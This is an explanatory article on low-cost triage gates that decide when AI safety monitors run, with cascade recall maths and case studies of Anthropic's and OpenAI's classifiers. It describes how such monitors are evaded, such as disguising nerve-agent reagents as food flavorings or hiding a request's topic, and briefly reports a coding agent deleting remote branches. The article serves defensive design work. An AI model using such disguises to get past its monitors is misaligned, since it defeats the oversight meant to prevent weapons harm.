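# Triage gates that decide whether an AI system runs its safety reasoning

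## What a triage gate is and how its errors are counted

A triage gate is an early check that uses little computation to estimate how risky a request or action is. The result determines whether an AI system runs a slower, fuller analysis, called safety reasoning. AI companies put these gates around chatbots, before coding agents run commands, and inside models that can think before they answer. A separate monitoring model or the main model itself may do the safety reasoning, but only for part of the traffic, and the rest goes through after the first check alone.

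*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind, which Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, suppose a student asks Claude why a reaction in a chemistry exercise gives off heat. While the model writes its reply, an activation probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text) keeps a running score of how harmful the exchange looks. The score stays below a fixed threshold, so the reply reaches the student without going through the system's more compute-intensive classifier.

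If someone asks how to synthesize a nerve agent, the probe's score rises above the threshold and the system escalates the exchange by sending it to a second stage. Here, that stage is a language model trained as a classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The system then adds the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, and either lets the reply continue or stops it.

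Finally, suppose someone wants the same nerve agent but has instructed the model to call each reagent a food flavoring. Attackers used this trick to get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers during red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail. If the disguise keeps the score under the threshold, the system treats this exchange as it treated the homework. This is a miss, a harmful case that a check lets through. The exchange never reaches the second stage, which might well have recognized the code words.

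### Where gates sit

In Anthropic's system, the gate runs before a separate monitor. OpenAI uses the same arrangement with different components, running a topic classifier before a reasoning monitor.

Gates can also screen an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries out programming tasks by running commands and editing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier replaces the human who would approve each risky command. A fast filter first gives only a yes or no on whether to block the command. The classifier reasons step by step only about flagged commands, considering what the command would do and whether the user authorized it. If the filter misses a command it should have flagged, the command runs. Anthropic's internal log of past incidents includes one in which an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository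 because it had misread an instruction.

The remaining place for a gate is inside the model or just ahead of it, where it decides whether the model thinks at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that picks a fast model or a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked, because in its tests such models followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted adversarial prompts. Newer Claude models decide for themselves whether to think, a setup known as adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, they base the decision on the complexity of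 the input. Since complexity is different from danger, a gate of this sort controls safety reasoning only as a side effect of controlling reasoning in general.

### What careful analysis costs

Triage gates are used because safety reasoning is expensive to run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, where OpenAI often began with strict policies and relaxed them later. OpenAI was already using gates in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small classifiers selected what its reasoning monitor would read. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that checking every interaction with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of running the service.

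If the gate uses *g* units of compute per exchange, the second stage uses *s*, and the gate escalates a share *e* of exchanges, the average compute per exchange is *g* + *e* × *s*, compared with *s* for full analysis of everything. In an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade (a chain of checks in which each stage sees only what the previous one escalated), the gate was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. With *s* set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The gate accounts for about 77% of that, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Their final version replaces the language model with a probe that reuses numbers Claude has already computed. This brings *g* almost to zero, so the average depends almost entirely on the share escalated. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports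 that the first generation of classifiers, which had no such gate, added 23.7% to compute, while the new system adds roughly 1%.

A monitor that writes out its reasoning before the user gets an answer adds a noticeable delay as well as expense. OpenAI therefore sometimes runs its safety reasoning alongside the conversation and intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem. This avoids the delay, but users can see some of the content before the monitor reaches a verdict.

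### Counting the errors

A gate can make two kinds of error, and the standard measures all come from one table of counts. The numbers here are invented, though the share of traffic escalated is close to Anthropic's. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful.

| | Gate escalates | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

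Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases the gate flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases the gate doesn't flag, here 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases the gate flags, 4,995 out of 99,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 90 out of 5,085, or less than 2%.

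A precision below 2% is mostly a result of how rare harmful requests are. If *p* is the prevalence of harmful requests, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the gate escalates a share of requests equal to *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*. When *p* is tiny, this share is very nearly *f*, so harmless requests largely determine how much safety reasoning the system runs. The share of requests that are harmful and get through is *p* × (1 − *r*), which does not include *f*.

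The threshold determines both error rates. Suppose the operator lowers it, so that recall rises to 97% and the false-positive rate to 10%. Misses drop from ten to three. The gate now escalates 97 harmful and 9,990 harmless requests, 10,087 in all, which about doubles the second stage's workload. Catching seven more harmful requests takes 5,002 more analyses, or roughly 715 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is, which these statistics don't measure. It may be justified for a pathogen but not for a crude joke. Lowering the threshold further usually catches fewer harmful requests per extra analysis, because those still under it are the ones that look most like ordinary traffic.

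Cunningham and colleagues made this choice differently for the two stages of their earlier cascade. They set the gate's threshold by recall, choosing one that flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming and accepting the resulting 10% escalation rate. They set the second stage by false alarms, so that on its own it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The weak point is that the gate's recall was measured on attacks that Anthropic's testers had already produced.

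Kramár and colleagues use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimizes a weighted average of the errors. A missed attack has a weight of 5, a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack has a weight of 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50. These weights suit a probe that makes the final decision, because attacks are rare and nearly everyone it could wrongly flag is an ordinary user. They would penalize false alarms far too heavily for a gate that only escalates.

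### Why false alarms are cheap and misses are silent

When a check refuses requests, a false alarm denies someone an answer to a reasonable question, whereas when it escalates them, a false alarm uses some computation and perhaps adds a short delay. During a month of scoring live traffic, the probe in Anthropic's final system escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, while the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the probe had refused by itself at the same threshold, it would have blocked the entire 5.5%. Cunningham and colleagues regard even the first-generation classifiers' 0.38% refusal rate as a limit on their practical use. Because a gate that escalates can tolerate more false alarms, it can be a small and fairly weak model.

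Users can sometimes see the delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards in which classifiers on the model's activations can pause the text streaming to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is harmless, the text resumes, so the escalation interrupts the user only briefly.

Developers tend to hear about false alarms that reach users. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* points people to a thumbs-down button beside the moderation warning. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. When ChatGPT began to switch models in the middle of emotional conversations, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, published an explanation that opened by acknowledging users' "strong reactions", as the software developer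 Simon Willison (2025) recorded. Even when no user notices a false alarm, the second stage examines the case and clears it, and an operator can estimate the gate's precision from those verdicts.

A miss leaves no such trace. The second stage produces no verdict on a case it never received, and a person who has just obtained forbidden instructions has little reason to report it. The operator's logs would show the bottom row of the table above, with 5,085 cases escalated and 94,915 passed. The second stage would sort the escalated cases into harmful and harmless, but nothing in the logs would distinguish the ten harmful cases that passed from the 94,905 harmless ones. Recall is therefore the one figure the operator cannot get from ordinary operation.

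Agents are a partial exception, since someone may notice a deleted branch. Even so, there is much less evidence from real use about misses than about false alarms. Anthropic measured the false alarms of its Claude Code classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, all from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. With so few cases, each one changes the miss rate by almost two percentage points.

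### Topic, suspicion and uncertainty

Two gates with the same recall may still measure different things, since a score that takes little compute can reflect the subject of a request, signs of an attack, or the gate's uncertainty.

OpenAI's gate sorts messages by subject. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier determines whether a message concerns one of the guarded areas, biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, and messages that do go on to the reasoning monitor. Escalating a biology student's homework is therefore correct, and high recall means that the classifier finds most messages about biology. It also means that the classifier finds most harmful biology requests only if they are as recognizable as biology as harmless ones are, and attackers who hide the subject are trying to make them less so.

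Anthropic's probe flags inputs that look suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their approach with OpenAI's, saying that their first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, which are inputs built to make a model give help it is meant to refuse. The homework should now pass, but the low-compute first-stage model has a harder task. It must tell a dangerous chemistry question from an innocent one, while a topic gate only has to recognize chemistry.

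A gate based on uncertainty needs two thresholds. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the system treats a case as harmless if its probe score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above the upper one. It calls a language model only for scores in between. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of cases, and the combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the idea within a single classifier, which evaluates its more compute-intensive terms only while the score from the less intensive ones stays in a middle band.

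*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) explains that widening the band should reduce misses but increase delay. Its measurements suggest the gain can be slight. When the margin on either side of the threshold grew from 0.05 to 0.15, F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, changed by at most a few thousandths on four of five datasets. On the fifth, which covered toxic language, the threshold was 0.15, so the wider band included every score from 0 to 0.30. Most samples went to the last stage, and the average delay rose from about 59 to 75 milliseconds.

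An uncertainty gate skips safety reasoning for inputs with very high or very low scores. It classifies high-scoring inputs as harmful, so false alarms there reach users just as they would from a single classifier that refuses. A well-disguised attack may score below the uncertain band, and widening the band catches it only if the band then reaches down to its score.

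## How a miss at the gate limits the whole system

A second stage judges only the cases that reach it. Suppose a two-stage cascade receives 1,000 harmful requests. The gate has a recall of 95%, so it escalates 950 requests and misses the other 50. The second stage recognizes 80% of those the gate escalates, or 760 requests. The system's recall is therefore 76%, lower than that of either stage. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on testing for neglected tropical diseases, pairs two medical tests with the same figures of 95% and 80%.

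Write *r*₁ for the gate's recall and *r*₂|₁ for the second stage's recall on the harmful cases the gate escalates. The recall of the whole system is

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂|₁

Because *r*₂|₁ is at most 1, *R* cannot exceed *r*₁. A perfect second stage would catch all 950 escalated requests, and the other 50 would still get through.

Sometimes it is better to improve the second stage before the gate, though. In the example, 190 of the 240 misses happen at the second stage. Raising recall there by one percentage point catches 9.5 more requests, while raising the gate's recall by one point catches about 8. The gain at the gate may be smaller still, because the newly escalated requests looked fairly harmless. But improving the second stage can recover at most those 190 misses.

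The ceiling applies to cascades that escalate what the gate flags. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this arrangement confirmation and contrasts it with screening, in which the second stage receives the cases that the first did not flag, and a flag from either stage counts as a detection. Under screening, recall cannot fall below *r*₁. However, if the first stage flags 5% of traffic, the second has to read the other 95%, which eliminates almost all of the compute savings. The paper describes an earlier implementation that had counted detections as in screening and compute as in confirmation, so no single system could have produced both figures.

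### The face detector of 2001

Computer vision systems had this problem long before chatbots did. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a face detector that ran at 15 frames per second on an ordinary desktop processor. The detector slid a small window over an image at many positions and sizes and checked each window for a face. The 130 test images produced about 75 million windows but contained only 507 faces, so almost all the work was ruling out windows.

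The detector had 38 stages. An early stage might test only a couple of simple contrasts, such as whether the eye region is darker than the cheeks, and a window that failed any stage received no further processing. Viola and Jones called the false-negative rate the "key measure" of such a filter. They showed that a first stage with two contrasts could catch every face in a validation set if they lowered its threshold far enough, though it then also passed 40% of the windows without a face. The full cascade contained about 6,000 contrasts, but it tested an average of only ten per window.

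In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, the journal version, Viola and Jones (2004) wrote the cascade's detection rate as the product of its stages' rates, each measured on the examples that reach that stage. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces keep about 90% overall. If each also passes 30% of non-faces, only about six in a million survive all ten. A stage can be poor at rejecting non-faces because later stages will reject more of them, but no later stage can recover a rejected face, so the recall targets are very high. With 38 stages, each would have to keep about 99.7% of faces to keep 90% overall.

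Viola and Jones could set these targets on a validation set because the faces in later photographs looked much like the ones in it, and nobody in the photographs was trying to avoid detection. People may try to get past a chatbot's gate with attacks unlike those in its validation set, so a 99% recall on known attacks may not carry over to new ones.

### When nobody knows how the errors overlap

Developers often know how well each stage performs alone, but not how well the second performs on the cases the first escalates. Let *r*₂ be the second stage's recall on all harmful cases. Multiplying *r*₁ by *r*₂ gives the system's recall only if the two stages err independently. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says this assumption is common in medical papers, partly because it simplifies the mathematics and partly because manufacturers rarely report how their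 tests depend on one another.

Without the assumption, it is still possible to bound the answer. In the example, the gate misses 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests. Suppose the second stage, reading all 1,000, would miss 200. If no request appears in both groups, the cascade loses 250 and its recall is 75%. If all 50 of the gate's misses are among the 200, it loses only 200 and its recall is 80%. In general,

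max(0, *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1) ≤ *R* ≤ min(*r*₁, *r*₂)

The range of possible combined recall is narrow here because the gate's recall is high. If two stages each had a recall of 60%, their combined recall could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and it would be 36% if their misses were independent.

The cascade reaches the top of its range when the two stages share blind spots, because the gate then loses only cases that the second stage would have missed anyway. But this also makes the second stage useless as a backup for the gate. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* reports that, generally, when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among the first test's positives and less sensitive among its negatives. At the top of the range in the example, the second stage catches 84% of the harmful requests it receives and would catch none of the 50 it doesn't receive. An operator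 who measured the 84% on escalated traffic would be wrong to assume it also applied to those 50.

A second test can miss the same case as the first. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines data on 1,309 patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten had cancer. The first test found nine of them, and the second found eight of those nine and missed the tenth again. Requiring two positive results would therefore have caught eight, the most possible given that the second test found only eight. If the two tests' errors were independent, the expected number would be 7.2. Accepting either positive result would have caught nine, no more than the first test alone. With only ten cancers, the strength of the overlap is very uncertain.

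### What the cost formula leaves out

As before, the average cost of a request is the gate's cost, *c*₁, plus the second stage's cost, *c*₂, times the share of traffic escalated, here written *p*:

*C* = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

The cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything when *p*, the share of traffic the gate escalates, is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs per input of the gate and the second stage. If the gate costs a third as much as the second stage, the cascade stops saving money once the gate escalates two-thirds of traffic.

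Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, add the correction that *c*₂ should be the second stage's average cost on the escalated cases, which may be longer or harder than typical ones. In one of their cascades, a small model sorted 600 requests into 150 categories and passed a quarter of them to a more expensive commercial model. The cascade cost 43% as much as using the commercial model alone. Its accuracy was 92.7%, compared with 91.3% for the commercial model, but the difference is eight requests and could easily be chance.

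Recall affects the cost formula only through the escalation rate, *p*. A gate that misses more harmful cases escalates slightly less often, so it costs slightly less to run. An operator who tunes the threshold by looking at the compute bill therefore won't be able to tell when the gate has become too permissive.

### When a gate is a single point of failure

Other safeguards may catch what the cascade misses, so a ceiling on the cascade's recall is not always a ceiling for the whole product. The gate is a single point of failure if its negative result is final and every other layer either skips the case or makes the same errors.

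Systems differ in how final a negative result is. When Claude Code's fast filter passes a command, the command runs, and anything it deletes may be impossible to restore. Anthropic's probe for chat keeps scoring while the model writes, so an exchange that passes after one sentence can still be escalated after ten. The face detector could also recover from some misses. Its windows overlapped, and Viola and Jones observed that each face usually produced several detections, so the detector could miss a face in one window and still find it in another.

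The chat model itself is the most obvious other layer, since it may refuse a harmful request that every classifier has passed. Suppose it would refuse half of all harmful requests. The 240 misses in the example would shrink to 120 if its errors are independent of the cascade's, but all 240 would remain if whatever disguise got past the cascade also gets past the model. Knowing the number of layers does little to show which case is closer to the truth.

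*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing, warns that a scorer and a judge from the same model family, differing only in their prompts, tend to fail on the same inputs. In the extreme case, the judge repeats the scorer's verdict and adds nothing. The survey recommends making the second stage meaningfully different, for example by using a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. This concern also applies to systems that combine several gates.

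Viola and Jones gained little accuracy when they let three similarly trained detectors vote. At a setting that produced 50 false detections over the test set, the detection rate rose from 91.4% to 92.1%. They attributed the small gain to the correlation between the detectors' errors.

### When low confidence is a good reason to escalate

Many cascades escalate a case when the low-cost first model is unsure of its answer, whichever answer that is. This rule is convenient because it needs only that model's own probabilities. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out when it is also the right rule.

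They begin with the best possible one. For a given input, let *a*₁ be the probability that the first model is correct, *a*₂ the probability that the second is, and *c* the cost of calling the second model, expressed in the same units as an error. Escalating is worthwhile exactly when

*a*₂ − *a*₁ > *c*

A confidence rule uses only an estimate of *a*₁ and escalates when that estimate is low. Suppose the first model has a 70% chance of being right about request A and the second model has a 95% chance. For request B, the chances are 55% and 57%. Escalation would gain 25 percentage points on A and 2 on B, but the confidence rule escalates B first.

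Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the confidence rule performs as well as the best possible rule at every escalation rate if ranking inputs by *a*₁ gives the same order as ranking them by *a*₁ − *a*₂. The two orders match whenever the second model is equally reliable on all inputs, such as when it is always right. A strong, general second stage therefore favors the confidence rule.

They also identify three situations in which the rule can fail, and they tested each with image classifiers:

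- The second model is a specialist. They trained one mainly on dogs, and the confidence rule kept sending it other pictures that the small model found difficult, though the specialist was even worse at those.
- The labels are noisy. When they assigned random labels to some categories in the training data, the rule spent its budget on images that neither model could classify.
- The data change after training. They trained both models on data with few examples of some categories and then tested them on a balanced set. The larger model coped better with the rare categories, and a rule that learned this did better than confidence alone.

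Each has a likely counterpart in safety work. A second stage that specializes in biological weapons may be little help with a conversation about self-harm. Borderline requests on which human reviewers disagree resemble noisy labels, and escalating them may mostly waste compute. Jailbreaks are a deliberate change in the data, and they can cause the gate to miss a harmful request, not just trigger a wasted analysis.

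The basic theory also counts every error equally, although Jitkrittum and colleagues note that it extends easily to weight errors differently. Suppose a gate is 99% sure that a request is harmless, and a miss would be 1,000 times as bad as running one analysis. Passing the request then carries an expected loss equal to running 10 analyses, so escalation is worthwhile if the second stage would catch just over a tenth of such misses. The confidence a gate needs before passing a request therefore depends on the possible harm, and for severe harms it can be well above 99%.

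All of this assumes that the model's confidence is informative. Rafe and Das tested this assumption on requests that fitted none of their 150 categories. They set each model's threshold so that about 5% of its accepted answers on ordinary requests would be wrong. The commercial model, Jev, then confidently placed 31% of the misfits in a category. Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored by the probabilities it assigned to each option, did so for 65.5%. It had given its top choice a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of decisions on that benchmark, so a threshold could barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The misfit requests were merely off topic and had not been designed to look familiar.

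One alternative is to train a small model to predict, from the first model's outputs, when the second would do better. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that this helped in all three of their problem cases. But the second model's errors may not be predictable from what the first model computes, and in one experiment even a very small network overfitted its training data. *SafeRoute* (2025) applies the idea to two of Meta's safety classifiers, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Its router uses the smaller classifier's internal state to predict when the larger one would be right and the smaller one wrong. Such cases were so rare in the training data that the developers had to add paraphrases. Such a router learns from mistakes that someone has already found and labeled, so there is no particular reason to expect it to recognize harmful content disguised in a new way.

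### A bound on unsafe outcomes, and the confident step it cannot cover

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines uncertainty and risk in one gate and derives a limit on how often the gate can let a conversation end badly. The system, SAFE-PRO, is for models that read images as well as text. In one example, a user sends a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks the model to follow the instructions on the labels. Mixing the two releases chlorine gas, and the request doesn't make clear whether the user means to mix them. If the gate fires during the model's reasoning, the model stops and asks the user a question. These questions, limited to three per conversation, replace a second stage.

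At each reasoning step the gate computes

*u* = 0.5 × entropy + 0.5 × risk

and fires if *u* is at least 0.65. Entropy measures how unsure the model was of the words it wrote in that step. Risk is a small network's estimate, based on the model's internal state, that the step leads to an unsafe answer. Both run from 0 to 1.

The proof calls a step critical if continuing from it without intervention would end unsafely with at least some chosen probability, *ρ*. It rests on three assumptions. The risk score is never further than *ε* from the true probability, at any step the model could reach. When the gate fires on a critical step, the chance that the danger remains afterwards is at most *δ*, which allows both for vague replies and for a model that helps even after the user confirms a dangerous plan. And a conversation ends unsafely only if the gate misses at least one critical step, or the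 question fails to resolve one, or the model has already used up its questions when it reaches one. From these, Cai and colleagues derive

Pr[unsafe] ≤ *m* × (*ξ* + *δ*) + Pr[*B*]

Here *m* is an upper limit on the expected number of critical steps in a conversation, and *B* is the event that the questions run out before a critical step. The miss term, *ξ*, is the expected fraction of critical steps whose entropy is so low that the gate might not fire. It is a worst-case figure, not a measured miss rate, because some of those steps will have risk scores high enough to trigger the gate.

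With invented values of *m* = 1, *ξ* = 0.05, *δ* = 0.10 and Pr[*B*] = 0.01, the limit is 16%. If the questions worked perfectly, it would fall to 6%, but the 5 percentage points that come from the gate would remain. This is the cascade's ceiling in another form. The limit also grows with the number of critical steps, *m*. At *m* = 10 the same values give 151%, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 100%.

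Cai and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the default settings. If the model is entirely confident in an unsafe step, for example because it has silently assumed that the user wants to combine the two cleaners, entropy is close to 0. Even with the maximum risk score of 1, *u* then reaches only 0.5, which is below the gate's threshold of 0.65. The gate cannot fire unless entropy is at least 0.3, however dangerous the step is. Only SAFE-PRO's training, which teaches the model to prefer safe lines of reasoning, addresses such steps.

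In theory, changing the settings can eliminate the miss term, which is zero if the threshold is no higher than the weight on risk multiplied by (*ρ* − *ε*). If *ρ* − *ε* is 0.8, this means lowering the threshold to 0.40, or keeping it at 0.65 and raising the weight on risk from 0.5 to about 0.81. Either change would make the gate fire more often on risky steps, and extra questions annoy users and use up the budget of three.

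The experiments only partly match the theory. Cai and colleagues tested the gate on 391 ambiguous requests with a simulated user who had harmful intentions. With the combined score, 15.8% of the conversations ended unsafely, and the model asked 0.6 questions per successfully completed conversation. With entropy alone, those figures rose to 30.8% and roughly two questions. That fits the proof that entropy alone can never guarantee a miss term of zero. But risk alone, which can offer that guarantee, did worse than the combined score, with 21.5% of conversations ending unsafely, so a better bound evidently does not necessarily mean a safer system.

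The assumption about the risk score is the hardest to meet. The score's measured calibration error averaged 4.6 percentage points, but the proof requires a limit that holds at every step. Cai and colleagues call the assumption an idealization. It is even less likely to hold under deliberate attack, because attackers look for the inputs on which the score is most wrong.

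## Topic classifiers in front of a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's monitor for dangerous biology has a gate that identifies only the topic, followed by a model that reasons about harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes both parts and gives error figures for each. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse websites, run code and read files from a user's connected accounts. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards it would use for a model that could.

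### How an exchange passes through the monitor

When the fast topic classifier decides that a piece of content concerns biology, the system escalates it to a reasoning model, which decides where the response belongs in a taxonomy of biological threats and so whether the user may see it. The taxonomy has three main categories:

- Biological weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA synthesis orders.
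- High-risk dual use covers help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual use covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

The reasoning monitor has to separate the weaponization and high-risk categories from all other biology. If a student asks how vaccines train the immune system, the topic classifier escalates the exchange, the monitor rates it low-risk, and the student gets an answer. The classifier also escalates a request for help with a failed respiratory virus experiment, but the monitor should block a detailed reply, even though the person asking may be a legitimate researcher. A request to book a restaurant never reaches the monitor.

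The system runs on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, and in each turn it scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output. The topic classifier may therefore miss a vaguely worded request but still flag the reply that names the organism. OpenAI acknowledges that users could briefly see disallowed information in a summary of the agent's reasoning, or in its visible steps, before the system blocks the final answer, but expects this information to contain too little detail to do much harm.

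The reasoning monitor comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments about whether content broke a policy. gpt-oss-safeguard is a public version that other developers can run with their own policies. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict.

Because the policy is an input, OpenAI can revise it faster than it could retrain a classifier. A topic gate suits this arrangement because it can stay the same if OpenAI moves the line between high-risk and low-risk biology, since the content on both sides is still biology. A gate trained to recognize harm would probably need new examples. The reasoning model's flexibility may be a bigger advantage than its accuracy, as OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples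 can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons directly from a policy.

### What the 2025 figures measured

OpenAI tested the two parts of ChatGPT agent's monitor separately, with different questions and different data.

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this concern biology? | Is this weaponization or high-risk dual-use content? |
| Test data | Prompts and replies representing production traffic | Deliberately difficult biology cases |
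| Labels | Synthetic | Assigned by biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. At that threshold, about a quarter of what it escalated was not biology. For every 100 pieces of biology content, it would escalate 96, plus about 34 pieces of other content. The reasoning monitor therefore has to read about 1.3 pieces of content for every piece of biology content in the traffic, almost regardless of how much of that biology is dangerous.

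A cascade's recall is the gate's recall on harmful content multiplied by the monitor's recall on the harmful content that the gate escalates. The table contains neither figure, so the product of the two reported recalls, 80.4%, isn't the recall of the system.

The classifier's 96.0% recall is measured on all biology content, hardly any of which is harmful. If 10,000 pieces of content concern biology and 20 of them are harmful, a classifier with 96% recall misses 400. Its recall on biology would be the same whether those 400 included all 20 harmful pieces or none. The classifier may do better on harmful content than on average, because a detailed question about growing a pathogen is more obviously biology than a passing remark about a houseplant. It may also do much worse if people asking harmful questions try to hide the subject.

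The test would have trouble detecting that second possibility, because a model presumably assigned the synthetic labels. If that model mistook a disguised question about a toxin for one about cooking, the test would count the question as non-biology and score the classifier as correct for passing it. The measured recall therefore leaves out any disguised question that also fools the labeling model.

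The reasoning monitor's 83.8% recall has nearly the opposite problem, because OpenAI built the test set partly from jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and partly from cases on the border between high and low risk. Recall is probably higher on plainly harmful requests and could be lower on new attacks designed to beat the current version.

Precision matters more for the reasoning monitor than for the topic classifier, because the monitor's false alarms block answers. More than a third of the cases it flagged in the difficult set were acceptable. OpenAI says it gave up some precision to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. The result on the difficult set doesn't show how often ordinary users lose legitimate answers, because harmless questions in ordinary traffic are usually easier to recognize but also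 vastly outnumber harmful ones.

### Harmful content that does not look like its topic

A topic gate can miss dangerous content when the wording fits a harmless topic. Text that uses the food-flavoring disguise, for example, reads like a recipe. The system also scans replies, so the attacker must get the model to keep up the disguise in its answer.

The choice of topics creates another gap. In July 2025, OpenAI described the classifier as checking whether content was related to biology, although the risk category it was meant to cover included chemical weapons. If it applied this test literally, it could have passed a purely chemical request. Later descriptions refer to a combined biological and chemical area. A perfect biology classifier would also have correctly passed a request for working code to attack a bank's computers, because such requests were outside the 2025 gate's scope.

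Dangerous projects also include ordinary tasks. Someone growing a pathogen may need to buy equipment or analyze measurements, and those requests may contain no recognizable biology. OpenAI considered a related risk, that someone might collect harmful information by asking a series of individually innocent questions. It judged the risk low after a test in which nonspecialists took hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. On the abrin quiz, people using ChatGPT agent averaged 50.5% and those without it averaged 44.7%. On the anthrax quiz, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%. The study was too small to detect a modest effect, and an hour is short for a threat that OpenAI expects to develop over weeks or months.

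OpenAI nevertheless tolerates some misses mainly because of that long timescale. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a family of models from July 2026, OpenAI says it worries less about one response getting past one layer because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help. If a system caught 80% of harmful exchanges and its misses were independent, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about one in ten million.

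An attacker who finds a disguise that works will use it again, though, so the misses are no longer independent. OpenAI concentrates its testing on universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. A reusable disguise that gets past the topic gate is especially useful because the reasoning monitor never produces the verdicts that could draw attention to the account. OpenAI separately scans conversations for accounts to ban, which might still reveal a pattern.

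### Adding cybersecurity and more classifiers

OpenAI extended the design to cybersecurity with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model, released in March, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a high level of hacking ability. For GPT-5.5, released in April, OpenAI describes a classifier that detects cybersecurity content and a reasoning monitor, similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, that sorts responses into a taxonomy of cyber threats. The monitor blocks some work that defenders also do, such as using agents to search for software vulnerabilities on a large scale, unless the user belongs to a program for vetted security professionals.

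Cybersecurity is probably harder to gate than biology. An exploit is a program, and a coding agent spends most of its time reading and writing programs. A single step of an attack, such as parsing a file or opening a network connection, may look like any other software task.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added topic classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They run on the two larger models, Sol and Terra, alongside an updated version of the older topic classifiers, and the system escalates content if any classifier flags it. The smallest model, Luna, has only the older kind. OpenAI kept the combined gate for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

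A gate that escalates on any flag finds at least as much as its best classifier. If two classifiers each find 95% of biology content, together they find between 95% and 100%, depending on how much their misses overlap. Their false alarms also add up. All the classifiers in this gate look for a topic, but those that read activations may miss different content from those that read text. A model that gives a useful answer to a disguised question has presumably worked out what the question is about, and its activations may show this when the text does not.

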